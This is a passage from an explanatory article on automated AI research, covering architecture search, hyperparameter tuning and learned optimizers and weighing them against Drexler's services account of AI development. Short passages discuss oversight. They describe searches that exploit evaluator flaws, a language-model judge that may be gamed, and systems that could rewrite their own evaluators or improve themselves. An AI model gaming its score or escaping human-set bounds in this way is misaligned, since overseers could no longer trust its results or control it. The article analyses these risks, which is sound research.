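# Automated AI research as bounded services: architecture search, learned optimizers and algorithm discovery

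## The services account of AI research and how to test it

Automated AI research uses software to do parts of the work of building AI systems. Since about 2016, researchers have written programs that search for neural network designs, training rules, algorithms and fast low-level code, and some companies now use the results in their own systems. Each program handles one kind of task. None of them looks much like the self-improving machine of older writing about AI, a single system that repeatedly redesigns itself, becoming more capable each time.

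K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, took early programs of this kind as signs of how AI would develop. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that AI technology can improve through many task-focused research services, without a self-improving agent. An AI service is an AI system that performs a defined task for a user or another system, within set limits of scope and resources. An agent is, roughly, a system that plans and acts in the world in pursuit of goals. Testing this services account means checking separately whether the services speed up AI research by much and whether they stay within their limits.

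### What goes into an AI model

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Its architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections, determines which simple operations the network applies to its input, in what order, and where each result goes. The weights start out mostly random, so the outputs are useless until the network is trained. The training program feeds in examples, measures the error with a formula called the loss, and computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. It then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

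The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into those shifts. The simplest one, stochastic gradient descent, subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from each weight. Adam, a common alternative, keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares to set the size of each shift. A training run repeats this step many thousands of times or more.

Hyperparameters, such as the learning rate (the "small multiple" above) or the number of layers, must be set before the run. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) notes that a run can take days, weeks or months, and that badly chosen settings can produce a poor network or a run that never converges on a solution.

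The kernels below all this are small programs that each carry out one operation, such as matrix multiplication, on a GPU or similar chip. A faster kernel should shorten every training step without changing the network's answers, apart from rounding.

Jaderberg and colleagues write the problem of choosing hyperparameters as two nested loops:

$$h^{*} = \arg\max_{h}\ \mathrm{eval}\big(\mathrm{optimise}(\theta \mid h)\big)$$

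θ stands for the weights and *h* for the settings. The inner part, "optimise", is an entire training run under the settings *h*. The outer part searches for the settings whose trained network scores highest. This score can differ from the training loss. For a translation system, it could be BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, which the gradient procedure cannot optimize directly.

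For a long time, a person ran the outer loop of training a model, looking at the result, changing something, and training again. A search program can take that person's place if it has a search space (the set of candidates it can consider), a method for proposing candidates from that space, and an evaluator (the program that scores each candidate). The method can be as simple as grid search, which tries evenly spaced values, or random search, which draws candidates at random and keeps the best. Both can run all their trials at once, which takes little time but many machines. Sequential methods use the results of earlier trials to pick later ones. They need fewer machines and generally find better settings, according to Jaderberg and colleagues, but they take longer because the trials run one after another.

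The same scheme also covers architectures and update rules, either of which can replace *h* without any other change to the formula. For a kernel, the score is speed, plus a check that the output is still correct. The steps that people can hand to a search program are therefore those where somebody can write down the candidates and compute a score without a human judge. Deciding what the network is for, or whether a benchmark measures anything worthwhile, fits the scheme less easily.

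### Drexler's argument

The idea of machines improving machines goes back at least to the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a sufficiently capable machine could design better ones and so set off an "intelligence explosion". Drexler accepted that such feedback is plausible, but objected to what he saw as a widespread assumption that it would run inside one agent. He described AI research as a set of loosely coupled technical tasks, such as architecture search, chip design, and the development of training algorithms and benchmarks, none of which requires a system that can do everything.

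He then supposes that advances in AI will let machines take over and speed up all human tasks, piece by piece. The parts of AI research that machines do not yet do are human tasks, so he concludes that these advances will let machines take over and speed up those parts too.

The logic is sound, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the supposition, which Drexler labels a hypothesis. A reader who expects that some human tasks won't be automated need not accept the conclusion. The argument also doesn't address pace or order, as Drexler points out, and this matters more for practical purposes. If designing the architecture takes a tenth of the effort in a project and a program makes that part instant, nine tenths of the effort remain. Piecemeal automation is compatible with both a fast take-off of the whole field and a long period in which the remaining human tasks limit its speed.

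The account therefore depends heavily on its examples. Drexler listed three cases of automated search as evidence that the process had begun: Jaderberg and colleagues' method for tuning hyperparameters during training; a search for gradient-descent rules by Bello, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning*; and a search for the building blocks of image-recognition networks by Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*. Alongside them he listed the field's ordinary software toolkits, which involve no AI. A later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, illustrates what such tools can do by describing how researchers derived the gradients for each family of models by hand until software such as Theano automated the calculus and opened the field to far more people.

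In a 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler had put the case more strongly. He said that AI systems were already designing a core part of AI systems "at a superhuman level", though he added that this was not revolutionizing the world. He also recalled a senior person at DeepMind telling him that choosing hyperparameters would require human judgment. By his account, a later DeepMind paper showed a program doing it better than people. These are factual claims about particular systems, and re-tests can support or refute them.

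In the 2019 report, Drexler qualified the examples by noting that people have to define the space an automated search covers. He expected new search spaces, along with fundamental innovations in architectures, optimization methods and the definition of tasks, to depend on human insight "for some time to come". The papers he cited support this. Zoph and colleagues fixed the overall layout of their networks by hand and gave the program a list of thirteen operations already common in published designs. Bello and colleagues supplied a list of mathematical ingredients that included two complete existing optimizers. When a search like this succeeds, part of the credit belongs to whoever drew up the list, and measuring that part takes a separate experiment. Drexler still argued that even narrow search could greatly speed up implementing and testing human ideas. That may well be right, but the three-step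 argument cannot establish how large the speedup would be.

Two further claims concern control. One is that development stays separate from the product. A translation service does not need to include the tools used to build it, and developers can test a fixed version before they release it. In Drexler's phrase, "stable systems build stable systems". Improvement then happens across the technology as a whole rather than within a single system that improves itself.

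The other claim is that optimizing a system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task. Designing a good network for a given job, on given machines and within an acceptable time, does not require open-ended action in the world, and neither does designing the system that designs the network. Drexler also argues that strong optimization narrows a system. For example, a race car cannot carry a busload of passengers, because the features that would let it do so would slow it down. He says this holds only if the objective is limited in space, time and scope, and the score penalizes resource use and side effects.

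The one gap those conditions leave is evaluator exploitation. A search can stay within its budget and still find a candidate that scores well through a flaw in the evaluator, without doing the task any better. If such a flaw exists, pressure to raise the score makes this more likely. Limits on a task keep the search from moving on to other tasks, but they don't ensure that the score is a good measure of performance.

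### Five tests of fit

Drexler offers no checklist, but his descriptions of services are specific enough to yield one.

1. The task has a fixed objective and a fixed budget. Drexler characterizes services as delivering "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". A search that stops after 1,000 trials meets this. A standing instruction to make AI better, with no limit on computing time, does not.

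2. People set the search space and the score. Drexler distinguishes taking part in the research loop, which slows it down, from guiding it by setting objectives and assessing results, which can happen outside the loop. A program may therefore run millions of trials unattended and still pass. It starts to depart from the account when it also chooses what to search for or rewrites its own evaluator.

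3. The search system does not rewrite itself. This needs some care, because a search may well produce something that goes into the next version of the search system. Drexler's model allows that, provided a separate process builds, tests and releases the new version. The contrast is with a system that changes its own workings as it runs.

4. People can inspect the result. An update rule written as a short equation is easy to read; a learned optimizer, which is itself a trained neural network, is not. Drexler would not rule out the latter, since he holds that opaque components are compatible with a system whose overall behavior people can understand and control. The minimum is a stable object that someone can test before using it.

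5. The result feeds into later AI development. Drexler's recursive loop consists of algorithms, training methods and tools that serve both as products of research and as components of further research. A network that sorts holiday photographs may be an excellent service and still contribute nothing to the loop.

Passing is a matter of degree, and Drexler concedes that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe agents. The tests also identify something different from what others mean by similar words. *When AI builds itself*, published by the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI system able to design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and the company wrote that it was "not there yet". Much automation can happen short of that point, and all of it could in principle take the form of services.

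### Three questions about any claimed gain

The five tests don't measure whether a system delivered an improvement, so a worthless system can pass all of them. An invented example shows how quickly a judgment about improvement can change.

A team has an image classifier that makes errors on 10.0% of test images. It builds a search program that trains 1,000 candidate designs for a tenth of a GPU-day each (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day), so the search uses 100 GPU-days. After full training, the best design has an error rate of 8.0%, and the team announces that automated search has cut errors by a fifth. A second team then runs comparisons.

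| Method | Search cost in GPU-days | Error after full training |
|---|---|---|
| Old design, default settings | 0 | 10.0% |
| Old design, tuned by hand | 5 | 8.6% |
| Random search in the new search space | 100 | 8.2% |
| Search program in the new search space | 100 | 8.0% |

The size of a gain depends on the baseline, which is the method that a claimed improvement has to beat. The two-point gain here holds only against a design that nobody had tuned. Careful tuning by hand closes 1.4 points of the gap. Random search in the same space closes another 0.4, which suggests that the people who chose the space contributed more than the program that explored it. The program's own contribution is the remaining 0.2 points, and it may be nothing if repeated training runs of one design differ by about that much. Zoph and colleagues reported a similarly small margin, with random search doing only slightly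 worse than their own method on the small image collection where they ran their search.

Whether a search saves compute overall depends on how much training is done with the design it finds. Suppose the search took 100 GPU-days, and the new design reaches 8.6% error, the same as the tuned old design, in 3.5 GPU-days of training instead of 4. Each run saves half a GPU-day, so the team must train 200 networks to recover the compute used by the search. A laboratory that trains 20 a year would need ten years. If each training run took 4,000 GPU-days, the same proportional saving would be 500 GPU-days, and the first run would save five times the compute the search used.

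This assumes that the saving holds after a thousandfold increase in scale. The last question is therefore whether the gain holds at other scales and on other tasks. Search programs usually test candidates on small stand-ins, because a full training run for each one would take too much compute. Bello and colleagues scored each update rule after training a two-layer network for five passes over the data, and Zoph and colleagues searched on small images before moving their design to a larger collection. In the invented case, if the saving shrinks from 12.5% to 1% on the large network, each run saves 40 GPU-days, and the savings cover the compute used in the search only on the third run. If the design also does worse than the old one on speech or text, the team has a useful component for image classifiers rather than a general advance in how to build networks.

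## Architecture search and automated tuning: what the developers reported

The simplest systems leave a network's design alone and tune only the settings of its training run. Bayesian optimization is a standard way to do this one trial at a time. After each trial, the program fits a statistical model to all the results so far. For any setting that nobody has tried, the model gives a predicted score μ and a measure σ of how uncertain that prediction is. An acquisition rule combines the two numbers, and the next trial goes to the setting where the combination is largest. One common rule simply adds them:

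$$h_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_{h}\ \big[\mu(h) + \kappa\,\sigma(h)\big]$$

The constant κ sets how much weight the search gives to uncertainty. Suppose a learning rate close to an earlier success has a predicted accuracy of 92%, uncertain by 0.5 points, while one from an untested region has a predicted accuracy of 91%, uncertain by 2 points. With κ = 1 the totals are 92.5 and 93, so the program tries the untested region next. The result reduces the uncertainty there, and the program recomputes the totals. With κ = 0 the search would tend to stay near its best result.

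Jaderberg and colleagues' population-based training avoids the wait between trials that slows sequential methods. It starts like random search, with a few dozen networks ("workers") training side by side under different settings. The program ranks them at intervals. In one version, a worker in the bottom fifth copies the weights and settings of a worker drawn from the top fifth, multiplies each copied setting by 1.2 or 0.8, and continues training. No run restarts from the beginning, so the search takes about as long as a single run. Because the settings change during training, the search produces a schedule of settings rather than a single fixed set.

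The reported gains were largest in games. On DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D environments, the best agent's average score rose from 93% to 106% of human performance. On four Atari games it rose from 147% to 181%, and on small StarCraft II tasks from 36% to 39%. The baseline in all three cases was random search with the same number of workers, so the comparison is reasonably fair on compute. The DeepMind Lab agents did worse when the team trained them again with the final settings fixed throughout, so changing the settings during the run accounted for much of the benefit.

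The machine translation baseline was harder to beat because people had already tuned its settings heavily, by hand and with Bayesian optimization. The method raised the test score slightly, from 22.30 to 22.65 BLEU, using 32 GPUs in parallel and a reduced version of the translation model. The learning-rate schedule it found closely resembled the one people had designed. Of the paper's experiments, this one comes closest to the contest with human judgment that Drexler recalled in his talk.

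### The controller and the cell

Because an architecture is a structure of variable size, it needs a different kind of proposal method from a single number such as a learning rate. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) described networks as strings of symbols and used a small recurrent network, the controller, to generate the strings. For each layer, the controller picks settings such as filter height, filter width and number of filters, with each choice depending on the ones before it. The system then builds the network, trains it, and measures its accuracy on images held out from training.

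That accuracy has no gradient with respect to the controller's weights, since the choices are discrete. Zoph and Le therefore used reinforcement learning, which needs only a score:

$$\nabla J \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla \log P(a_t \mid a_{t-1},\dots,a_1)\,(R_k - b)$$

Here *m* is the number of networks in a batch, *a*ₜ is the *t*-th choice in the string, *R*ₖ is the reward that network *k* earned, and *b* is a moving average of earlier accuracies. The update makes a network's choices more likely if its reward is above *b* and less likely if it is below.

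Zoph and Le ran this on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, and tested 12,800 networks generated by the controller. The best design had an error rate of 4.47%. The researchers then added 40 filters to every layer, which lowered the error rate to 3.65%. They had also chosen where to put the two pooling layers (which shrink the image) and run a small grid search over the winner's training settings. They mainly compared the result with DenseNet, a hand-designed network with an error rate of 3.74%. The same table lists a newer variant, DenseNet-BC, which had a lower error rate than the searched design (3.46%) and fewer weights. Zoph and Le acknowledge this but don't count it as an exact comparison, because the variant uses a weight-saving trick that the search did not include.

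The result on text was stronger. On the Penn Treebank, a small collection of English, the searched recurrent cell reached a perplexity of 62.4 against 66.0 for the previous best. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about the next word, and lower is better.)

*Neural Architecture Search* (2018), a survey of the field, puts the compute for this work at 800 GPUs for three to four weeks. NASNet, the system of Zoph and colleagues, needed less compute because its controller designs only two small modules, called cells. A normal cell keeps the image the same size, and a reduction cell halves its height and width. People then stack as many copies of both as the task needs, each with its own weights.

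Even a small cell allows thousands of designs. In a reduced version of the search space that Pham, Guan and colleagues used in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (2018), the cell has four nodes, and the first two are the outputs of the two preceding cells. Node 3 takes two inputs, which may be the same, from those two nodes. It applies one of five operations, such as a convolution or a pooling step, to each input and adds the results. That gives 2 × 2 × 5 × 5 = 100 possibilities. Node 4 can draw on three earlier nodes, so it has 3 × 3 × 5 × 5 = 225, for a total of 22,500 combinations. Because the order of addition doesn't matter, many of these describe the same cell, and merging the duplicates leaves about 6,600.

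A network needs a normal cell and a reduction cell, so the controller chooses among 22,500², or about 506 million, combinations. The experiments used seven nodes per cell, which by the same arithmetic gives about 2.6 × 10²⁵ combinations. Pham and colleagues give 1.3 × 10¹¹, mainly because their formula counts the choice of operation once per cell instead of once per node. A search can train only a tiny fraction of these designs, so it has to rely on good designs being fairly common or on similar designs having similar scores.

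NASNet's search ran on 500 GPUs for four days. With extra training techniques, a large network built from its cells reached an error rate of 2.40% on CIFAR-10, against 2.56% for the best earlier record. The more important result was that the cells also worked on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. A network built from them reached 82.7% accuracy, 1.2 percentage points above the best published human design, with 28% less computation per image.

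Some of that lead may come from the training method. NASNet's developers also introduced a way of randomly switching off paths inside a cell, more and more often as training goes on. The developers of AmoebaNet, the next system, found that this added about 0.3 points on ImageNet.

### Evolution, shared weights and a continuous search space

In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018), Real, Aggarwal and colleagues kept NASNet's cells and replaced the controller with evolution. Their program keeps a population of 100 trained networks. In each cycle it draws 25 at random, copies the design of the most accurate one, and usually makes a single random change, either rerouting a connection or swapping an operation. It then trains the new network, adds it to the population, and removes the oldest network, however accurate.

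The usual rule in this kind of evolution removes the worst member instead. Real and colleagues suspected that this rule favoured lucky networks. Accuracy varies slightly between training runs of the same design, so a network that got lucky once could stay in the population throughout the experiment and fill it with descendants. With ageing, a design can last only if its copies keep doing well when trained from scratch. Ageing also did better in a toy problem where noise was the only difficulty, which supports the explanation but doesn't prove it for real networks.

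The paper's best evidence is a controlled comparison in which evolution, reinforcement learning and random search each had five runs of 20,000 networks, with the same code and hardware. Evolution reached half of its final accuracy in roughly half the time that reinforcement learning took. By the end the two were about equal, both ahead of random search. The evolved networks also needed less computation per image than those from reinforcement learning.

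The headline figures are less informative. AmoebaNet-A, the best evolved design, had an error rate of 3.34% on CIFAR-10, compared with the 3.41% that NASNet's developers had published for a network of similar size. On ImageNet the two were practically tied, with accuracies of 82.8% and 82.7%. Enlarging AmoebaNet-A to 469 million weights, more than five times as many, raised its accuracy to a record 83.9%. People produced AmoebaNet-D by extending the evolutionary trend by hand, and it won a competition for the lowest cost of training on ImageNet.

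All of these searches trained thousands of networks and then threw the weights away. Pham and colleagues' system, ENAS, reuses them. It builds one large network that contains every candidate, so two candidates with the same operation in the same place share that operation's weights. Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the controller samples candidates and the system updates the shared weights on a pass through the training images. In the second, the shared weights stay fixed while the controller learns from the candidates' accuracy on held-out images. The search took 11.5 hours on a single GPU. Its cells had an error rate of 2.89%, somewhat worse than the 2.65% of a NASNet of comparable size.

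*Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that sharing weights among candidate architectures keeps any single one from reaching its best performance and comes with no guarantee of convergence. A candidate's score during the search can therefore be a poor guide to its rank after proper training.

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, got rid of the controller too. Their method places all the candidate operations on every connection at once and takes a weighted average of their outputs:

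$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{o \in \mathcal{O}} \frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o' \in \mathcal{O}} \exp(\alpha_{o'})}\; o(x)$$

𝒪 is the list of operations, and each operation has an adjustable number α. The choice between operations has become a matter of degree, so gradient descent can work on it directly. The search then has two objectives, one inside the other:

$$\min_{\alpha}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}\big(w^{*}(\alpha), \alpha\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^{*}(\alpha) = \arg\min_{w}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w, \alpha)$$

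In the inner line, the weights *w* minimize the loss on the training data for a given architecture. The outer line picks the architecture whose trained weights do best on separate validation data. This is the same nested loop as in hyperparameter tuning, except that both levels use gradients. Solving the inner problem exactly would require a full training run for every small change in α, so DARTS approximates the solution with a single training step and alternates between the two levels. When Liu and colleagues instead fitted α and *w* to the same pooled data in one test, the error rate rose to 4.16%, worse than random search.

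At the end of the search, the program has to turn the mixtures into a definite network by keeping only the strongest operations. If three operations on one connection have α values of 2, 1 and 0, their shares of the average are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The final network keeps the first at full strength and drops the other two, although they supplied a third of the mixture during the search. Liu and colleagues describe this mismatch as a weakness of the method.

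| System | Search cost in GPU-days | Weights, in millions | Reported error on CIFAR-10 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First controller search (2016) | 16,800–22,400 | 37.4 | 3.65% | DenseNet, designed by hand: 3.74% |
| NASNet (2017) | 2,000 | 27.6 | 2.40% with cutout | Shake-Shake, designed by hand: 2.56% with cutout |
| AmoebaNet-A (2018) | 3,150 | 3.2 | 3.34% | NASNet-A: 3.41% |
| ENAS (2018) | 0.45 | 4.6 | 2.89% with cutout | NASNet-A: 2.65% with cutout |
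| DARTS (2018) | 4 | 3.3 | 2.76% with cutout | Random search in the same space: 3.29% with cutout |

The error rates in the table are not directly comparable. Cutout, which blanks out a patch of each training image, lowered NASNet-A's error rate from 3.41% to 2.65% without any change to its architecture, a larger improvement than most of those between one search method and the next. The GPU-days are not directly comparable either, because AmoebaNet's search ran on older, slower GPUs than NASNet's. The compute used for search still clearly fell, by more than a thousandfold in under two years, while accuracy changed by about a percentage point.

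Liu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by retraining the older cells in their own code. NASNet-A then had an error rate of 2.83% and AmoebaNet-A 3.12%, against 2.76% for DARTS. Random search in the DARTS space was only half a percentage point behind DARTS, an early sign that it competes well with these methods. On the Penn Treebank text dataset, they did not match the perplexity of 55.8 reported for ENAS. They got 58.6 when they trained the published cell in their setup and 63.1 when they used the public search code.

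The cells DARTS found did less well on datasets other than those used to find them. On ImageNet, with networks kept small, its cell had an error rate of 26.7%, against 26.0% for NASNet-A and 24.3% for the best AmoebaNet. The cell it found on the Penn Treebank had a perplexity of 69.6 on WikiText-2, a larger collection of text, against 65.9 for a well-tuned hand-designed network.

The last two systems of this early period came from Google in 2019. EfficientNet searched for one small image network, then enlarged it with a fixed rule that increases depth, width and image resolution together, so the search had to run only at the small size. The Evolved Transformer applied evolutionary search to the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, and started from the human design instead of random candidates. It matched the original's translation quality with fewer weights.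 All the results from this period are now dated, because they come from networks of at most a few hundred million weights, mostly on image collections that researchers have since moved on from.

### Searches that start from a trained language model

Training thousands of large language models from scratch to compare their architectures is too expensive, so some recent searches start with a finished model and look for a more efficient version of it. NVIDIA's Puzzle (2024) uses distillation, which trains one network to reproduce another's outputs, to create more efficient replacements for parts of the original model. It then selects a combination that runs fast on the intended hardware. The company's Jet-Nemotron (2025) also starts from a trained model, but it focuses on attention, the operation that relates each word of a text to the others, and replaces most of it with more efficient alternatives.

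*Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), a successor, describes such a search in detail. The developers compressed a model with 120 billion weights, of which 12 billion are active for any one token (a word or part of a word), into a model with 74 billion weights, of which 9 billion are active. They first set a memory limit and translated it into a target number of weights, taking into account the length of the texts, the number of simultaneous users and the precision of the stored numbers. At the usual sixteen bits each, 74 billion weights would need 148 gigabytes. At about two bits each, they take up some 18.5 gigabytes, which leaves room for working memory on a 24-gigabyte graphics card.

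A set of adjustable numbers ψ, the router, controls which parts of the parent model remain. Training minimizes a sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(\theta, \psi) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{budget}}(\psi)$$

The first term measures how far the smaller model, with weights θ, departs from its parent. The second penalizes architectures that miss the size target, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Both terms adjust the router, but only the first, the distillation term, adjusts the model's weights. Like DARTS, the method uses gradient descent to choose the architecture, but its aim is to match the parent's outputs. The search therefore reduces the compute needed for an existing level of ability and offers little reward for exceeding it.

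Other teams search for small models directly instead of starting from a parent model. *Nemotron-Flash* (2025) describes a search over hybrids that mix attention with Mamba layers, which process text in sequence with a fixed amount of memory. The main goal was to reduce latency, the delay before a model responds. A variant of the search aimed to get the most from a given number of weights. Its chosen design scored over 1.21% higher in accuracy on commonsense reasoning than every baseline of 500 million weights, and its perplexity was lower by more than 0.74. The final Nemotron-Flash models also use a hand-designed way of normalizing weights during training, so their performance doesn't reflect the search alone. *LLMForge* (2026) takes a similar approach, with a search that accounts for the hardware of phones and other small devices.

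### Language models that propose architectures

In every system described so far, people listed the available operations in advance. ASI-Arch replaces that list with a language model that writes the code for new architectures. Xu, Liu and colleagues applied it to linear attention in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (2025). Linear attention keeps a running summary of the text, so its computation grows in proportion to the text's length, rather than with the square of the length as in ordinary attention.

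In each round, a language model reads summaries of earlier experiments and relevant entries from a database that condenses about 100 papers, then writes a modified design. Another model checks that the idea is new and that the code makes sense. The system trains the network, sends any error messages to a debugging model, and stops runs that look abnormal. A further model analyzes the results for the next round. A design's score gives equal weight to its training loss, its benchmark results, and a language model's rating of qualities such as novelty and elegance.

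The first stage ran 1,773 experiments on networks with 20 million weights. Of the designs tested, 1,350 passed the filters and beat the baseline, an existing linear-attention design called DeltaNet. The team trained about 150 of them at 340 million weights and counted 105 as state of the art. It then trained five at 1.3 billion weights. The whole project used about 20,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 830 GPU-days.

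The best of the five averaged 52.01% over 14 benchmarks, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2, a strong human design. Xu and colleagues emphasize that their 0.97-point gain over DeltaNet is nearly three times Mamba2's gain of 0.34. The paper first appeared as "AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery", after the DeepMind program that beat a leading Go champion in 2016, and *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) still cites it under that title.

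The paper's table gives little support for that title. "Three times" is a ratio between two small differences. The table has only one set of scores for each model and doesn't show how much they would vary if training were repeated. One benchmark can also change the average considerably. DeltaNet's gated variant averaged 0.58 points below DeltaNet, and 0.47 of those points came from one set of yes-or-no questions. One of the five finalists beat DeltaNet by just 0.07 points and scored below Mamba2. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary Transformer.

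Selection probably inflated the gains too. On the benchmarks used in the search, the five finalists beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points. On six new benchmarks, the lead shrank by more than half, to 0.29 points, and one finalist fell behind DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues reasonably take the remaining lead as confirmation that the designs did not merely fit the original benchmarks.

Speed is another weak point. The winning designs add processing paths to DeltaNet, and the automatic monitor stopped a run for slowness only if training ran at less than half the baseline's speed. A design could therefore take nearly twice as long to train and still count as an improvement.

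Xu and colleagues guarded against some forms of evaluator exploitation. The monitor also stopped runs with suspiciously low loss, which can mean that a network has access to the words it should be predicting. At the second stage, the program changed later words in a text and checked that the network's internal values for earlier words stayed the same. The language-model judge is harder to secure. As results improve, further gains add less to the measured parts of the score, so the judge's rating counted for relatively more later in the search. Its ratings kept rising throughout, which could reflect better designs or designs that suit the judge.

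Xu and colleagues say that ASI-Arch removes the fixed search space of earlier methods. This is literally true, since the language model can write any code, but people still chose linear attention as the problem, DeltaNet as the starting point, and the papers for the database. The researchers also had a language model trace where each component of the designs came from. It attributed 51.7% of the ideas to the human literature, and 48.6% of the ideas in the 105 best designs.

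## Learned optimizers and learned update rules: what the developers reported

Another line of work automates the design of the optimizer rather than the network. One optimizer can train many different networks, so an improvement could help many of them. An optimizer that reached the same loss in half the steps would roughly halve the compute for every run that used it.

Plain gradient descent uses only the current gradient *g*ₜ. The training program computes it from a small batch of examples, so it is noisy. Momentum smooths out the noise by keeping a running average *m* of past gradients for each weight *w* and moving the weight along that average:

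$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, g_t, \qquad w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\, m_t$$

Here η is the learning rate, and β, often 0.9, sets how slowly old gradients fade. Some versions leave out the factor (1 − β), which only rescales the learning rate.

Adam adds a second running average *v*, of the squared gradients, and divides by its square root:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

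$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}$$

The usual values are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, and a tiny ε prevents division by zero. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first, and the terms with hats correct for this.

The division makes the step almost independent of the gradient's scale. A weight moves by about η per step whether its gradient is always 0.001 or always 10. If the gradient instead flips between 1 and −1, the size of *m* settles at about 1/19 while *v* stays near 1, so the weight barely moves. AdamW, the usual baseline in the work below, adds weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Both Adam and AdamW store two extra numbers per weight, compared with one for momentum.

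### Searching for a formula

Bello and colleagues' search, one of Drexler's three examples, used a controller like the one in early architecture search. The controller built each rule from groups of five choices: two quantities (such as the gradient or a running average), a function to apply to each, and an operation to combine the results. With up to four groups in a rule, a typical search space held between a million and 100 billion rules. A search usually took less than a day on 100 ordinary processors.

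Many of the sampled rules contained the product sign(*g*)·sign(*m*), which is +1 when the gradient and its running average point the same way and −1 when they don't. Bello and colleagues named two families of rules built on it:

$$\text{PowerSign: } \Delta w = -\eta\, e^{\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\,\mathrm{sign}(m)}\, g \qquad\quad \text{AddSign: } \Delta w = -\eta\,\big(1 + \mathrm{sign}(g)\,\mathrm{sign}(m)\big)\, g$$

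PowerSign multiplies the gradient by about 2.72 when the two agree and by 0.37 when they disagree. AddSign doubles it or drops it altogether.

The reported gains depended on the baseline. When no optimizer had a learning-rate schedule, the best AddSign variant reached 94.3% accuracy on an image network with 9 million weights, against 92.3% for plain gradient descent, but that variant's formula already changed during training. When every optimizer had a schedule that lowered the learning rate, plain gradient descent reached 95.3% and the rules found by search reached between 95.1% and 95.4%. PowerSign raised a translation system's score from 24.5 to 25.0 BLEU, even though people had tuned that system for Adam. On the Penn Treebank, PowerSign did worse than Adam, with a perplexity of 64.8 against 63.3.

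The two rules have not held up well on newer networks. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) tried both on vision transformers, which apply the Transformer architecture to images. The rules' accuracy on ImageNet was 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points below AdamW's. They were presenting a competing optimizer, but they tuned the learning rate and weight decay for every method.

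At Google, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) ran a far more open search in *AutoML-Zero*, looking for entire learning algorithms and starting from empty programs. Each program had one part to set up memory, one to make a prediction, and one to learn from the correct answer. The search could fill these parts with 65 operations of roughly high-school level, which excluded derivatives and all machine learning concepts. It used the same kind of evolution as AmoebaNet.

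Good programs are extremely rare in such a space. Even for fitting a straight-line relationship with only the necessary operations available, random search found about one acceptable algorithm in ten million. Evolution was five times as efficient on that problem, and its advantage grew on harder ones. In cell-based search spaces for architectures, by contrast, random search came close to the best methods.

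In one experiment, the search had to reproduce the behavior of small "teacher" networks with random weights. When programs were scored on a single teacher, the winning program had that teacher's weights written into it. When they were scored on many teachers, memorizing no longer worked, and evolution produced a two-layer network together with code for backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients. The researchers had again restricted the search to operations that such a network needs, so it was more constrained than "from scratch" suggests.

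With the full list of operations, the best evolved program told pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart with 84.1% accuracy. A hand-designed two-layer network got 82.2% after tuning with the same total compute. Both results are weak for image recognition, and the search space could not express convolutions, which most image networks then relied on. People also had to remove useless instructions from the output, test which of the remaining ones mattered, and look for expressions that happened to equal a good learning rate on the search tasks but would fail elsewhere. Real and colleagues describe this last step as time-consuming.

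### Lion

Chen and colleagues kept the idea of evolving programs but made the problem much narrower. Their programs receive the weights, the gradient and the learning rate, and return an update. They can use 45 mathematical functions and, like Adam, store two variables per weight. Every search began with 1,000 copies of AdamW.

The starting point mattered, since the best of two million random programs still performed well below AdamW. The search also contributed, since evolution clearly beat a search limited to AdamW's constants, even though the limited search had four times the compute.

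Each candidate trained a small model for up to 20 minutes on one TPU, Google's chip for neural networks. Before running a program, the system traced how its outputs depended on its inputs and looked the result up in a table. By the end, about 89% of new programs were equivalent to earlier ones and needed no test. The full procedure took about 3,000 TPU-days and consisted of five searches followed by another round from the best program found.

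A larger problem was that the score came from models that took less than 1/10,000 of the compute needed to train the intended ones. In many searches the score kept rising after performance on larger test tasks had begun to fall. Chen and colleagues therefore required a promising program to beat the baseline on a task ten times larger than the one used in the search before they tried it on one a hundred times larger.

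The program that came through still needed editing. It clipped the gradient and took its arcsine, and people deleted both steps after finding that quality did not drop. It computed a hyperbolic cosine and then overwrote the result before using it. It also divided a number by the square root of its own square, which is a roundabout way to take its sign. After these changes the rule, called Lion, fits in three lines:

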